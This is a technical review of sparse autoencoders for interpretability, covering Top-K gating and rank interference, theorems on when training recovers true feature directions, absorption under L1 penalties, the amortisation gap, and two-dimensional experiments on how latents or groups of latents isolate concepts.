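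In higher dimensions, the condition "latent i outranks latent j" is a linear inequality, because the difference between two linear scores is also linear. For any fixed set of latents allowed to outrank latent i, the inputs where no other latent outranks it form a convex region. Top-K keeps latent i when at most k − 1 others outrank it, so the full region where it is kept is the union of these convex regions over all possible sets of k − 1 latents. This union need not be convex. With k = 1 there is only one convex region, so the full region can be non-convex only when k is at least 2.

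Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Projecting Assumptions*, describe these pieces as high-dimensional pyramids. If the encoder has no biases, doubling h doubles every score without changing the ranking, so only the direction of h affects which latents are selected. They conclude that Top-K suits concepts that differ in angle, and that its more flexible regions can separate some concepts that no single flat boundary could. They also think it works poorly when some concepts need more latents than others, because k is the same for every input.

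Top-K allows at most k latents to be active on any input. If k is 8, it can't match a concept that requires the overlap of ten latents' regions, and a wider dictionary helps only if it offers a group of eight or fewer that works. A latent may also never activate because k or more others outrank it on every input. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) calls such latents "dead-by-TopK".

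### How cross-talk changes the ranking

Top-K can choose the wrong latents even when k is exactly the number of features present. Take three feature directions in a plane, (1, 0), (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6), with encoder weights equal to the directions and no biases. Suppose feature 1 has value 1, feature 3 has value 1.1, and feature 2 is absent. The input is then h = (0.12, 0.66), and features 1, 2 and 3 score 0.12, 0.6 and 0.3. Feature 2 scores highest because the horizontal components of features 1 and 3 mostly cancel, which leaves h closest to feature 2's direction. With k = 2, Top-K therefore keeps latents 2 and 3 and drops latent 1.

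With k = 2, Top-K keeps latents 2 and 3. The decoder returns 0.6 × (0.6, 0.8) + 0.3 × (−0.8, 0.6) = (0.12, 0.66), which is exactly h, even though one of the two active latents is wrong and rank interference has kept latent 1 out of the top two. Makhzani and Frey took low reconstruction error as a sign that their encoder was selecting the right latents, and this example shows why that inference is risky.

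They also proved a condition under which the selection must be right. Let μ be the largest overlap between any two directions, in absolute value, and let k features be present with values between z_min and z_max. Cross-talk can raise the score of an absent feature to at most kμz_max. It can lower the score of a present feature to no less than z_min − kμz_max. All the present features therefore rank above all the absent ones if

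kμ ≤ z_min / (2z_max).

When all features are equally strong and every overlap is at the Welch bound, Top-K is guaranteed to select the right features if no more than 14 are active, for 16,384 directions in 768 dimensions. This is the same limit as for the ReLU encoder. It falls to seven if the weakest active feature is half as strong as the strongest. Random directions do worse because a few pairs overlap far more than average. Their largest overlap would be about 0.2, which would lower the limit to two even for equally strong features.

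These are worst cases, in which all the cross-talk has the same sign. A rough calculation, not taken from the papers discussed here, gives a better idea of what usually happens. Suppose 34 features are present, all with value 1, out of 16,384 with random directions in 768 dimensions. The encoder reads each feature along its true direction, and k is also 34.

The score of an absent feature is the sum of its overlaps with the 34 present ones. Each overlap has a mean of zero and a variance of 1/768, so the sum has a variance of 34/768 and a standard deviation of 0.21. The score of a present feature is 1 plus its overlaps with the other 33, so it has a mean of 1 and almost the same standard deviation.

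An absent feature would have to be unusually lucky to reach the top 34, but there are 16,350 of them. Top-K's cut-off is roughly the value t at which the expected number of scores above t is 34. At that point, the number of present features below t equals the number of absent features above it. If both kinds of score follow a Gaussian distribution, t is about 0.74:

- This is 1.25 standard deviations below the mean for present features. About 10.5% of them fall below it, and 10.5% of 34 is 3.6.
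- It is 3.52 standard deviations above the mean for absent features. About 0.022% of them exceed it, and 0.022% of 16,350 is also 3.6.

So three or four of the 34 slots go to absent features, which displace the same number of present ones. The next table repeats the calculation for other cases, always with k equal to the number of features present.

| Dimensions | Features present | Standard deviation of cross-talk | Cut-off | Slots lost to absent features |
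|---|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | 16 | 0.14 | 0.64 | 0.08 |
| 768 | 34 | 0.21 | 0.74 | 3.6 |
| 768 | 64 | 0.29 | 0.87 | 21 |
| 384 | 34 | 0.30 | 0.93 | 14 |
| 1,536 | 34 | 0.15 | 0.63 | 0.2 |

The number of errors grows much faster than the cross-talk. Going from 16 to 64 present features doubles the standard deviation of the cross-talk but raises the number of lost slots from about one per 12 inputs to 21 per input. When features differ in strength, the weak ones are less likely to be selected. If one of the 34 had a value of 0.5 rather than 1, it would reach the cut-off only about 12% of the time.

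A real autoencoder could do better than this if training finds readout directions with less cross-talk, or worse if it learns the wrong directions. Features in language also occur in related groups, and their directions are not random.

Classical sparse recovery theory gives a similar result. In *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions on Sparsity Pattern Recovery*, Fletcher, Rangan and Goyal (2008) studied a method that picks the k directions with the largest absolute correlation with the data, which is nearly what Top-K does here. They proved that when the features are equally strong, the n directions are random and there is no noise, slightly more than 8k ln(n − k) dimensions are enough to find all k features with a probability that approaches 1 as the problem grows. For 34 features out of 16,384, that is about 2,600 dimensions.

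According to an earlier result, the lasso, which balances reconstruction error against the total size of the values, needs about 2k ln(n − k) + k + 1 dimensions, or roughly 700 in this case. Both formulas are limits for very large problems, so the exact figures are unreliable here, but 768 lies between them. Top-K may therefore lose some slots because it ranks the scores in a single step, even though h contains enough information to identify the right features.

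### Letting the number of active latents vary

In the calculation so far, k equalled the number of features present. A fixed k cannot match that number on every input if the number varies, and Gao and colleagues themselves called a fixed number per token "likely suboptimal". The table extends the calculation by keeping k at 34 as the number of features changes. For comparison, the last column uses a fixed cut-off of 0.74, as a JumpReLU might.

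| Features present | Top-K with k = 34 | Fixed cut-off of 0.74 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 24 false positives, no misses | no false positives, 0.1 misses |
| 34 | 3.6 false positives, 3.6 misses | 3.6 false positives, 3.6 misses |
| 50 | 2.6 false positives, 19 misses | 30 false positives, 8 misses |

When only ten features are present, Top-K fills the other 24 slots with cross-talk, because about half of all absent features have positive scores and there are always enough of them to fill the slots. The fixed cut-off is nearly perfect in this case. With 50 features present, cross-talk increases and the fixed cut-off lets a lot of it through. Top-K blocks most of it but misses 19 of the features present. A variable number of active latents is clearly better when few features are present, but when many are present, the better choice depends on whether false positives or misses matter more.

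Real inputs do seem to vary in how many latents they need. Bussmann and colleagues found that a BatchTopK autoencoder used a single latent on some inputs and more than 80 on others. Many of the inputs with very few active latents were the marker that opens each text, which carries little information. At an L0 of 32, BatchTopK reconstructed activations better than Top-K on both GPT-2 small and Google's Gemma 2 2B. On Gemma, BatchTopK also had lower reconstruction error than JumpReLU at every sparsity level, but it preserved the model's predictions better only at the sparsest level, k = 16.

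BatchTopK's advantage over Top-K can be small. Lee, Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating and Designing Sparse Autoencoders by Approximating Quasi-Orthogonality*, also trained both kinds on layer 8 of GPT-2 and, with k = 32, measured normalised errors of 0.081 for BatchTopK and 0.082 for Top-K. Sharing the budget also widens the competition, since a latent now competes with latents on other inputs. *Distribution-Aware Feature Selection for SAEs* (2025) describes this as an "activation lottery", in which rare but extremely strong activations crowd out features that are active often and moderately. It proposes restricting the competition to a pool of candidate latents.

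Newer designs let the gate determine how many features are active for each input. *SoftSAE* (2026) learns an input-dependent k through a smooth version of Top-K, and *Improving Sparse Autoencoder with Dynamic Attention* (2026) uses sparsemax, a function whose number of non-zero outputs depends on the scores.

Lee and colleagues instead try to derive the number from theory. Their gate, Top-AFA, starts from the squared length of the activation vector. If h is a sum of features with directions of length 1, then

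‖h‖² = Σ fᵢ² + Σ fᵢfⱼ(wᵢ·wⱼ), with the second sum over all ordered pairs of different features.

When the directions are nearly orthogonal, the second sum is small and the length of h is close to the length of the vector of feature values. Top-AFA therefore sorts the positive scores from highest to lowest and adds latents in that order until the length of the code is as close as possible to the length of h. On input A from the first table, keeping one, two, three or four latents gives lengths of 3.00, 3.23, 3.35 and 3.38. If h has a length of 3.35, Top-AFA keeps three. An extra loss term, (‖z‖ − ‖h‖)², trains the autoencoder to match the two lengths.

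The formal guarantee behind this is weak. Lee and colleagues bound the error in ‖f‖² using ε(d − 1), where ε is the largest overlap and d is the width of the dictionary, and the upper limit is informative only if that product is below 1. Their GPT-2 dictionaries have 12,288 latents in 768 dimensions, so the product would be about 430 even if every overlap were at the Welch bound. For random directions, the approximation is much better than the guarantee. In the example with 34 equal features, ‖h‖² would typically be within about 2 of the correct value, 34. But features that often occur together and have positively overlapping directions would make h systematically too long.

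In the experiments, Top-AFA with the loss coefficient that Lee and colleagues recommend kept between 2,037 and 2,104 latents active in layers with only 768 dimensions. Any vector in such a layer is a combination of at most 768 independent directions, so an almost perfect reconstruction with over 2,000 active latents is not an achievement. Top-K with k = 1,024 had errors just as close to zero. On layer 6, where Lee and colleagues report that Top-AFA did best, its normalised error was 0.000164, compared with 0.000165 for BatchTopK with half as many active latents.

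Top-AFA still needs tuning, but of the loss coefficient instead of k. Reducing the coefficient from 1/32 to 1/128 on layer 6 lowered L0 to 315 and raised the error to 0.132, about five times the error of Top-K with 256 active latents.

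## Theorems on when training recovers the true features

Even if a model's activations are exact sparse sums of feature directions, a sparse autoencoder can fail to find those directions in three ways. More than one dictionary may fit the data. The true dictionary may fit but have a higher training loss than a false one. Or the true dictionary may have the lowest loss, but gradient descent may stop at a different one. Most of the apparent conflicts between theorems about these failures come from their different assumptions.

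### Do the data determine the dictionary?

Classical work on sparse coding shows that only one dictionary fits the data when few features are active on each input, the feature directions don't overlap too much, and the data contain varied combinations of active features.

Sparsity and low overlap ensure that, for a given dictionary, each activation has only one sparse code. Suppose two different codes, each with at most k non-zero values, produced the same activation. Their difference would have at most 2k non-zero values, and the dictionary would map it to zero. This is impossible if every group of 2k directions is linearly independent. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) use the slightly stronger condition that the length of any combination of 2k directions is at least a fixed fraction of the length of its list of coefficients.

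When features appear in varied combinations, the data determine their directions. If trees and sidewalks always appeared together in the same proportion, a single "sidewalktree" direction would fit as well as two separate ones. Once trees also appear alone, representing them with the combined direction requires a second direction to cancel the sidewalk, so combining them no longer reduces the number of directions used. Peng and colleagues give this example and also prove a uniqueness theorem. Suppose the true dictionary has d directions and describes every activation exactly using at most k of them. Another exact, equally well-behaved dictionary must be the same one if it has the same d and k, if it has a smaller k, or if it has fewer directions and uses fewer than 2k at a time. A smaller dictionary of this kind can therefore be exact only if it sometimes uses at least 2k directions at a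 time.

The theorem requires every set of k features to occur together, and in more proportions than any finite dataset can contain. Some real features can't occur together, since a word that starts with S can't also start with T. The theorem also assumes that activations have no residual, but real activations do.

*Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (Chen, Sheen and colleagues, 2025) limits how often features co-occur instead of requiring every combination. Among inputs that contain one feature, the share that also contain any other given feature must be well below 1/√d, where d is the number of features. The paper also assumes a bounded number of active features per input, reasonably strong features and nearly orthogonal directions. Any other dictionary that meets the same conditions then has approximately the same directions, or splits some of them into several parts. For 16,384 features,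 1/√d is 0.8%. Related features in language easily exceed that, since all text about labradors is also about dogs.

### When the true dictionary minimises the loss

*On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studies an autoencoder whose encoder uses the same directions as its decoder, with no biases and no sparsity penalty. The features are independent and identically distributed. Full recovery is stricter than learning the right directions, because the latents must also equal the true feature values on every input, ignoring their order and any unused latents.

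Cui and colleagues' positive result covers extremely sparse features. As the probability that a feature is active approaches zero, inputs with several active features become negligible compared with inputs that have one. On inputs with one active feature, the true dictionary recovers that feature exactly, and the ReLU removes all cross-talk as long as no two directions have a positive dot product. The true directions then minimise the loss, provided there are at least as many latents as features. The paper also states that this solution is unique when there are equally many latents and features, but its written proof covers only the case of two orthogonal features.

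Language models violate both conditions. Their autoencoders usually have tens or hundreds of active latents per input. At most 2m directions in m dimensions can have no positive dot products with one another, so the limit in 768 dimensions is 1,536. The paper's own synthetic test also far exceeds the limit, with 200 features in 20 dimensions, where the maximum is 40. In that test, fewer true features activated each latent as the features became sparser, as the theory predicts. A Top-K gate can tolerate positive overlaps. For example, with k = 1 and one active feature, that feature's own latent always scores highest.

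Cui and colleagues show how recovery fails when features are less sparse. If features with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1) have values 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8, the activation is (0.5, 0.2), and the true dictionary gives values of 0.5, 0.2 and 0. These reconstruct the activation perfectly, but the second feature, which is the strongest, appears weaker than the first, and the third appears inactive. No encoder could recover the original values, even with the correct directions, because the two opposed features partly cancel, as in the earlier one-dimensional example.

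The paper also claims that the true weights minimise the loss at any sparsity when overlapping directions form opposite pairs or polygons. This holds for opposite pairs, which reconstruct exactly, but fails for three directions at 120 degrees. When two of those features are active with value 1, both readings are ½ and the reconstruction is half the activation. Scaling the weights so that every reconstruction grows by a factor of 1 + ε lowers the squared error on these inputs from 0.25 to about 0.25 − ε/2, while raising it on single-feature inputs from 0 to only ε². A small increase therefore lowers the loss whenever two-feature inputs occur. The published proof sets the average reconstruction error to zero, which isn't enough to make the gradient zero.

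Errors in the feature values can therefore cancel in the reconstruction. If e is the vector of those errors and W is the true dictionary, the reconstruction loss is ‖We‖², whereas the squared error in the feature values is ‖e‖². In the example with opposed features, e = (0, 0.8, 0.8), so ‖e‖² is 1.28 but ‖We‖² is 0.

To narrow this gap, Cui and colleagues propose a reweighted loss that puts more weight on errors in activation coordinates that seem to carry fewer features, judging roughly by each coordinate's variance. In synthetic tests with less sparse features, this reduced the error in the feature values but barely changed the reconstruction error. On Pythia-160M, a small language model, it raised the average auto-interpretability score by 3.8 percentage points across 12 layers. That score measures how well a language model can predict a latent's activity from a written description, so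 it tests interpretability rather than recovery of the true features.

The theory gives only weak support for this method. Reweighting can't restore features that cancel, because a reconstruction error of zero stays zero when reweighted. The paper also compares the two losses only at the true weights, which doesn't show that training on the new loss would end closer to those weights.

### Zero loss with the wrong directions

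*A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Tang, Saini et al., 2025) allows the encoder and decoder to have different weights. It approximates the training loss by the sum of the errors made when each feature appears alone. If all features are equally common, the approximation is off by at most C times the square of the average number of active features, where C is the largest possible squared error. The theorem requires that average to be at most one, so it doesn't cover inputs with dozens of active features.

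The approximate loss is zero exactly when the autoencoder perfectly reconstructs each feature direction presented on its own. Many incorrect dictionaries satisfy this condition. Suppose the features lie along (1, 0) and (0, 1), and three latents have the directions (0.71, 0.71), (0.71, −0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71) in both encoder and decoder. The activation (1, 0) gives scores of 0.71, 0.71 and −0.71. The ReLU sets the last score to zero, and the decoder returns (1, 0). By symmetry, the autoencoder also reconstructs (0, 1) exactly, so the loss is zero even though no latent points along a feature.

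This is compatible with the uniqueness theorems, because their other conditions rule out such dictionaries. Tang and colleagues prove non-uniqueness for a loss without a sparsity penalty. The false dictionary above needs two latents per feature, with a total activity of 1.41 instead of 1, so an L1 penalty would favour the true dictionary. Top-K with k = 1 would too, since a single latent can reproduce a feature only if its decoder direction matches the feature's. Peng and colleagues limit the number of active directions, and Cui and colleagues prove uniqueness only when there are as many latents as features. In practice, if k is well above the true number of active features, a false dictionary can still reconstruct perfectly.

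Tang and colleagues propose a remedy called "feature anchoring", which fixes some of the learned directions to known ones. They report much better recovery on synthetic data, but the method requires knowing some of the true features in advance.

### How an L1 penalty produces absorption

Sparsity penalties can also favour the wrong dictionary. Suppose every dog adds (1, 0) to the activation and every labrador adds a further (0, 1). The activation is then (1, 0) for other dogs and (1, 1) for labradors. Two dictionaries reconstruct both exactly:

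| "Dog" latent | "Labrador" latent | Code for other dogs | Code for labradors | L1 total for labradors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 1, 0 | 1, 1 | 2 |
| (1, 0) | (0.71, 0.71) | 1, 0 | 0, 1.41 | 1.41 |

The second dictionary has a lower penalty, but its dog latent doesn't activate on labradors, which is absorption. Training can move gradually from the true dictionary to this one. If the labrador direction tilts towards the dog direction by an angle t, the total for labradors becomes 1/cos t + 1 − tan t, which starts to fall immediately and reaches 1.41 at 45 degrees. The true dictionary is therefore not a local minimum.

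*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) derives a general condition of this kind for ideal sparse coding with an L1 penalty, where each activation can have any non-negative code. For any two latents, the second latent's values are shifted to have a mean of zero and then scaled to have a minimum of −1. At any local minimum of the loss, the negative of the cosine between the two latents' directions must lie within the range that these scaled values cover while the first latent is off.

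If the second latent is off whenever the first is off, as with labradors and dogs, that range is the single point −1. The cosine must then be 1, so the two directions must be identical. An optimal dictionary therefore can't contain a latent that is active only when another is. It can avoid such pairs through absorption, or through feature splitting, where separate latents for individual breeds replace the general dog latent. Independent sparse features satisfy the condition at any angle.

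A wider dictionary encourages more splitting. If two latents with different directions combine to reconstruct an activation, a new latent pointing at that activation can reproduce it with a smaller L1 penalty. With enough latents, the optimum can have a separate latent for each distinct direction in the data, where directions are measured from the decoder's offset.

Dorrell checked the condition on an autoencoder trained on layer 8 of GPT-2 small. Among 3,700 sufficiently active latents, no pair violated it on the training distribution, but some did on code, on French and German Wikipedia, and on activations from other layers. This suggests that real training approaches an L1 optimum. The result doesn't show whether the model has nested features, because the optimum excludes nested latents whether or not it does.

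Peng and colleagues seem to reach the opposite conclusion because they use a fixed limit, k, on the number of active directions instead of an L1 penalty. They prove, with an adjustment for nested features, that a large enough dictionary recovers both parents and children. With k = 2, both dictionaries in the table have zero loss, so nothing favours absorption. With k = 1, only the absorbing dictionary can reconstruct labradors. The theorem therefore requires k to match the true number of active features, which nobody knows for a real model.

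The two papers also differ on dictionaries that are too small. Peng and colleagues prove that such a dictionary approximately recovers the most common features, provided that each feature in every pair sometimes appears without the other. Dorrell shows that if the dictionary has a latent for dogs but none for labradors, part of the labrador direction must leak into the dog latent. Labradors never appear without dogs, so this case doesn't meet the theorem's condition. The leak resembles the blending that Chanin and colleagues call hedging.

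Peng and colleagues tested their predictions on two large text-embedding models, using dictionaries with widths from 512 to 131,072. About 70% of the latents in dictionaries of roughly 4,000 had a match in all five larger sizes. For hierarchies of word prefixes, places and species, recovery at every level was highest at one of the two largest widths, although parent features sometimes became harder to find at intermediate widths. These results are evidence against endless feature splitting over that range. However, matching latents show only that two dictionaries learned similar features, which could be wrong in both.

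### Where gradient descent stops

Tang and colleagues give a small example in which training gets stuck. Two features lie along (1, 0) and (0, 1), only one is active at a time, and a Top-K gate keeps one latent. Latent 1 has encoder weights (1, 1) and decoder weights (½, ½), while latent 2's weights are all zero. Latent 1 responds to both features and reconstructs each as (½, ½), for a total squared error of 1, compared with 0 for the true dictionary.

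No small change to the weights reduces the error. Latent 1 scores 1 on both inputs, so latent 2 would still rank second and stay inactive, and latent 1 alone can't bring the total error below 1. This rank interference keeps latent 2 dead. Moving latent 2 to a badly reconstructed input would let it activate, which helps explain why resampling dead latents works. Tang and colleagues argue that such traps are common and that nested features create absorbing ones. The existence of a trap doesn't show how often training from a random start ends in it.

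Chen and colleagues prove a positive result about training itself. Their method, bias adaptation, sets biases directly instead of by gradient descent. It periodically measures how often each latent is active, meaning its score is positive. It then lowers the biases of latents that are active more often than a target frequency and raises the biases of those that are almost never active. The other weights train on the reconstruction loss alone. Because some features are much rarer than others, the full version, Group Bias Adaptation, gives groups of latents different target frequencies. For example, ten groups might have targets ranging from 10% to 0.1% of inputs.

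The guarantee covers a simplified version with one group, a fixed bias, a smooth approximation to the ReLU and random Gaussian feature directions. The proof starts with enough random latents that, for every feature, at least one begins much closer to it than to the other features. The negative bias keeps that latent inactive on most inputs, so the feature is unusually common among the inputs that activate it. Each update moves the latent towards those inputs and therefore towards the feature. With high probability, after a bounded number of steps, every feature has a latent almost exactly aligned with it.

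This requires a very wide dictionary. If p is the target frequency and each input combines s equally strong features, the formula gives a width of roughly d(1/p)ˢ latents. For 4,096 features in 128 dimensions with three active at a time, the highest target the theorem allows is about 1/256, which gives roughly 70 billion latents. The formula is meant for very large problems, so this number is only a rough guide, but the experiments needed far fewer latents. Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to an assumption that latents train independently. In a real autoencoder, once one latent has learned a feature, the reconstruction error no longer contains it, so training does little to push other latents toward the same feature.

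They compared Group Bias Adaptation with Top-K in this setting, using 100,000 samples and 16,384 latents. A feature counted as recovered if the angle between it and some latent was at most a third of the smallest angle between any two features. Both methods recovered nearly all the features, so the experiment doesn't show that a method with a guarantee recovers more features than one without. Group Bias Adaptation did settle at about three active latents per input without that number being set in advance, whereas Top-K requires choosing k. The task was fairly easy, because the features were independent and equally strong, and the cross-talk from three of them in 128 dimensions has a standard deviation of only about 0.15.

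Other tests looked more closely at the conditions that language violates. With 256 features, recovery dropped sharply as the largest co-occurrence share approached 1/√256, or about 6%, consistent with the theory. When half the features were less than 0.3 times as common as the rest, the single-group version failed to recover many of the rare ones. The grouped version still recovered a good part of them when they were less than 0.1 times as common.

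On the language model Qwen2.5-1.5B, Group Bias Adaptation reconstructed activations about as well as Top-K and learned more consistent directions across random seeds. An L1 autoencoder was even more consistent in three of four comparisons.

### The amortisation gap

The amortisation gap is the extra loss from using one encoder for every activation instead of finding the best sparse code for each. *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill et al., 2024) proves that an encoder made of one linear map and a simple gate has such a gap. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) adds that the gap closes only if the encoder is flexible enough and trained well enough to return the best code for every activation.

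The three directions at 120 degrees show why, even when the dictionary is exactly right and at most two features are active. Latent 1 should equal 1 when feature 1 has value 1, whether or not feature 2 or feature 3 is also active. Its score is a linear function of the activation, so it is correct with or without feature 2 only if its encoder weights have a dot product of 1 with the first direction and 0 with the second. The three directions add up to zero, so the dot product with the third must be −1. If feature 1 has value 1 and feature 3 has value 0.4, latent 1 therefore equals 0.6 instead of 1.

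A bias can't repair this, because the correct reading is a different linear function on each side of the first direction. JumpReLU and Top-K don't help either, since an active latent still returns a single linear function of the activation. Sparse optimisation gets both cases right by choosing a code separately for each activation.

The amortisation gap can affect the dictionary as well as the codes, because the decoder learns from the encoder's codes. In the calculation above, larger weights lowered the loss for these three directions by compensating for readings that were too small. Peng et al. and Dorrell avoid this problem by giving every activation its best allowed code, so their theorems describe a trained autoencoder only to the extent that its amortisation gap is small.

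## Experiments on synthetic concepts in two dimensions

The theorems in the previous section are about feature directions. Zhang and colleagues instead tested whether latents match concepts, meaning sets of inputs that share a label. They used points in a plane, where one can draw each concept and the region in which each latent is active. One dataset has eight separate clusters and the other has twelve that partly overlap. Each cluster is one concept, with 10,000 points spread evenly over it. The researchers trained ReLU and Top-K autoencoders at many widths and sparsity levels with ten random seeds, and analysed 900 ReLU and 1,450 Top-K autoencoders per dataset.

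The experiments test which regions the two gates can mark out. They do not test whether the decoder directions are right, because these inputs are not sparse sums of feature directions. In the first dataset, every point belongs to exactly one concept, so no second concept can add cross-talk.

The score is F1. Let P be the share of a latent's active inputs that belong to the concept (precision), and let R be the share of the concept's inputs on which the latent is active (recall). Then

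F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

A perfect match scores 1. With eight clusters of equal size, a latent that is active everywhere has P = 1/8 and R = 1, so it scores 0.22.

### When one latent can isolate a concept

A ReLU latent in the plane is active on one side of a straight line. Whether one line is enough depends on convex hulls. The convex hull of a set of points, written conv, is the shape of a rubber band stretched around them. Let C be the concept and N all the other data, including its boundary. Zhang and colleagues prove that one ReLU latent can separate C from N exactly when the two hulls don't meet:

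conv(C) ∩ conv(N) = ∅.

A group of latents can do more. Count the group as active only where all its latents are active. Some finite group can then separate C from N exactly when

conv(C) ∩ N = ∅.

The other data may now surround the concept, as long as none of it lies inside the concept's hull. This condition is sufficient because a line can separate any point of N from conv(C). That line also cuts off other points nearby, and because N is bounded, finitely many lines cut off all of it. The condition is also necessary because the region where every latent in the group is active is convex, so if it contains C, it also contains conv(C) and any other data inside that hull.

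In one example, the target is a disc of radius 1 centered at (0, 0), and four other discs of the same radius are centered at (3, 0), (−3, 0), (0, 3) and (0, −3). The convex hull of the outer four covers the target, so no single latent can isolate it. A latent active where x + y > −1.5 covers the target and two other discs, for an F1 of 0.5. A latent active where x + y < 1.5 covers the target and the remaining two, for the same F1. Both are active together only in the strip between the two lines, which contains all of the target and none of the other discs, so requiring both to be active gives an F1 of 1.

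Groups also reduce the number of latents needed. A thousand concepts need at least a thousand latents if each must have its own, but 45 latents can form 1,035 different groups of one or two. This count doesn't show that the groups' regions have the right shapes, or that training would find them.

### Scores on separate clusters

Hindupur and colleagues had already found the limit on single latents, using clusters at different distances from the origin. Their best ReLU and JumpReLU latents scored 1 on a cluster that a line could separate from the others, and at most 0.5 on one that no line could. Top-K latents did about equally on both clusters and not very well on either, although the best one captured the first quite well. Their design, SpaDE, scored 1 on both. SpaDE measures the distance from the input to a learned point instead of taking a dot product, so a latent can be active in a bounded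 area around that point.

Zhang and colleagues also scored groups. The table shows one cluster with neighbours on all sides and one at the edge of the data.

| Cluster | Gate | L0 | F1 with one latent | F1 with a group | Latents in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| surrounded | ReLU | 9 | 0.405 | 0.887 | 7 |
| surrounded | Top-K | 7 | 0.441 | 0.958 | 3 |
| at the edge | ReLU | 9 | 0.475 | 0.996 | 3 |

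For the surrounded cluster, the single ReLU latent scored about 0.40, which is what a latent covering the target and three other whole clusters would score. Adding six more latents excluded most of the other clusters. The best Top-K score for this cluster at any sparsity level was 0.966.

The edge cluster meets the condition for a single latent, and in another of the autoencoders one ReLU latent reached an F1 of 1. But the dictionary in the table had no latent with its line in the right place, so it needed three. A concept may therefore need a group of latents because its position is awkward, or just because the dictionary is poor.

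Seven latents is probably an overestimate of what the surrounded cluster requires, because the experiment mainly built groups from the latents with the highest individual F1. When Zhang and colleagues searched all groups in smaller dictionaries, they found almost the same best scores with fewer latents. The code is also hardly sparse. The curves are for dictionaries with 16 latents, so an L0 of 9 means that more than half of the latents are active on a typical input.

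All these scores come from the best of ten seeds. This is reasonable for illustrating a theorem about what is possible, but a single trained autoencoder will probably score worse. The ten-seed averages show the same overall pattern, though even the score of a single latent varies widely between seeds.

Scoring by groups matters for real autoencoders too. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) gives the example labels "yellow head", "yellow crown" and "yellow throat". An autoencoder might represent all three with one latent for yellow and one for each body part. A test that matches each label to a single latent can't detect this arrangement, and would score the yellow latent as a poor match for all three labels.

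### Overlapping clusters and points outside the data

The second dataset is harder. For a cluster that overlaps one other, a group of four ReLU latents raised F1 from 0.710 to 0.928, and a group of five Top-K latents raised it from 0.782 to 0.909. For a cluster that overlaps three others, five ReLU latents raised F1 from 0.283 to 0.626. A Top-K group also clearly beat any single Top-K latent on this cluster, but its F1 was lower than for the cluster with one overlap.

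Part of the difficulty is that an overlapping neighbour has points right up to the edge of the concept. If the concept is a disc, a finite number of straight lines can't follow that edge exactly. A square drawn around a disc has 27% more area than the disc, an octagon 5.5% more and a 16-sided polygon 1.3% more. Doubling the number of sides, and so the number of latents, cuts the excess to roughly a quarter.

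Experiments in two dimensions make the method look better than it would in higher dimensions. For smooth convex concepts in r dimensions, Zhang and colleagues show that the excess error of the best group of m latents shrinks in proportion to m^(−2/(r−1)). In two dimensions, this rate is 1/m². In 16 dimensions, doubling the number of latents removes only about 9% of the excess. Their tests in 4, 8 and 16 dimensions are consistent with this result: as the dimension grows, errors are higher and improve more slowly.

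Hindupur and colleagues found a related problem that rarely arises in two dimensions. Their data had 128 dimensions and five clusters, each of which varied along a different number of dimensions, from 6 to 126. A Top-K autoencoder got a cluster's reconstruction error below 20% of its variance only when k was larger than the number of dimensions the cluster varied along.

Training also fell short of the accuracy that was possible. Zhang and colleagues placed boundaries around the overlapping concepts directly, without an autoencoder, and reached an error of 0.0142, where the error is the share of points on which the group and the concept disagree. The best trained ReLU autoencoder reached 0.0235 and stopped improving after three or four latents, and its dictionary didn't contain the better boundaries.

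A group can also match all the data and still have the wrong shape. The strip in the five-disc example extends forever in both directions, so a new point at (5, −5) would activate both latents although it is far from the target. Zhang and colleagues call matching the data separation, and they call it approximation if the group also excludes the empty space around the concept. To test for approximation, they added artificial points outside the clusters. When these made up 20% of the data, only about 1% of them fell inside the regions of the selected groups. But choosing groups that exclude such points raised the best ReLU autoencoder's error on the original points from 0.0235 to 0.0274, and to 0.0429 when the added points made up 80%.

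### Boundaries from rival latents

A single Top-K latent can pick out a region that would require several ReLU latents, because each competing latent adds a boundary. In the five-disc example, suppose there are three latents with scores 1.5, x + y and −x − y. With a ReLU, the first latent is active everywhere and has an F1 of 0.33. With Top-K and k = 1, it is active only where 1.5 is the highest score, which is the strip described earlier, and this latent alone has an F1 of 1.

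The same mechanism can also make the first latent a worse match for the target. If the second latent's bias goes up by 1, its score becomes x + y + 1, and it outranks the first latent wherever x + y is above 0.5, which includes 28% of the target disc. The first latent's precision is still perfect, but its recall falls to 0.72 and its F1 to 0.84. It is still a much better match than it was with the ReLU.

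The number of available boundaries grows quickly with the width. *SplInterp* (2025) proves that the region where Top-K selects a given set of k latents from a dictionary of d is convex and defined by k(d − k) comparisons, one for each pair of a selected and an unselected latent. With 16 latents and k = 7, that is 63 comparisons, whereas a JumpReLU autoencoder of the same width has 16 thresholds. Many of the 63 will be redundant in a plane, but Top-K still has more lines available as boundaries.

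This fits the result for the surrounded cluster, where three Top-K latents did better than seven ReLU latents, but it doesn't prove that the gate was responsible. The two kinds of autoencoder had separately trained encoders, so their lines were different and the rank-interference identity doesn't apply. The best Top-K result also came from 1,450 autoencoders, compared with only 900 for ReLU. Applying both gates to one frozen encoder would isolate the immediate effect of ranking, though not its effect on what the encoder learns.

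### Merged concepts and a hierarchy that isn't in the labels

So far, the groups were chosen to fit a concept as well as possible. For each concept C in the overlapping dataset, Zhang and colleagues also collected every latent that is active on all of C's training points. They call the region where all these latents are active the description of C. Ordering the concepts and descriptions by containment gives a structure called a concept lattice.

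Sparse autoencoders produced imprecise descriptions. Near an L0 of 2, 59% of concepts in ReLU autoencoders and 76% in Top-K autoencoders shared their description with another concept. Near an L0 of 64, 75% of concepts in ReLU autoencoders and 73% in Top-K autoencoders had a description that contained no other whole concept, although it could still contain parts of others. These figures pool all ten seeds. However, an L0 of 64 is extremely dense for a point in a plane, and people use these autoencoders mainly for their sparsity.

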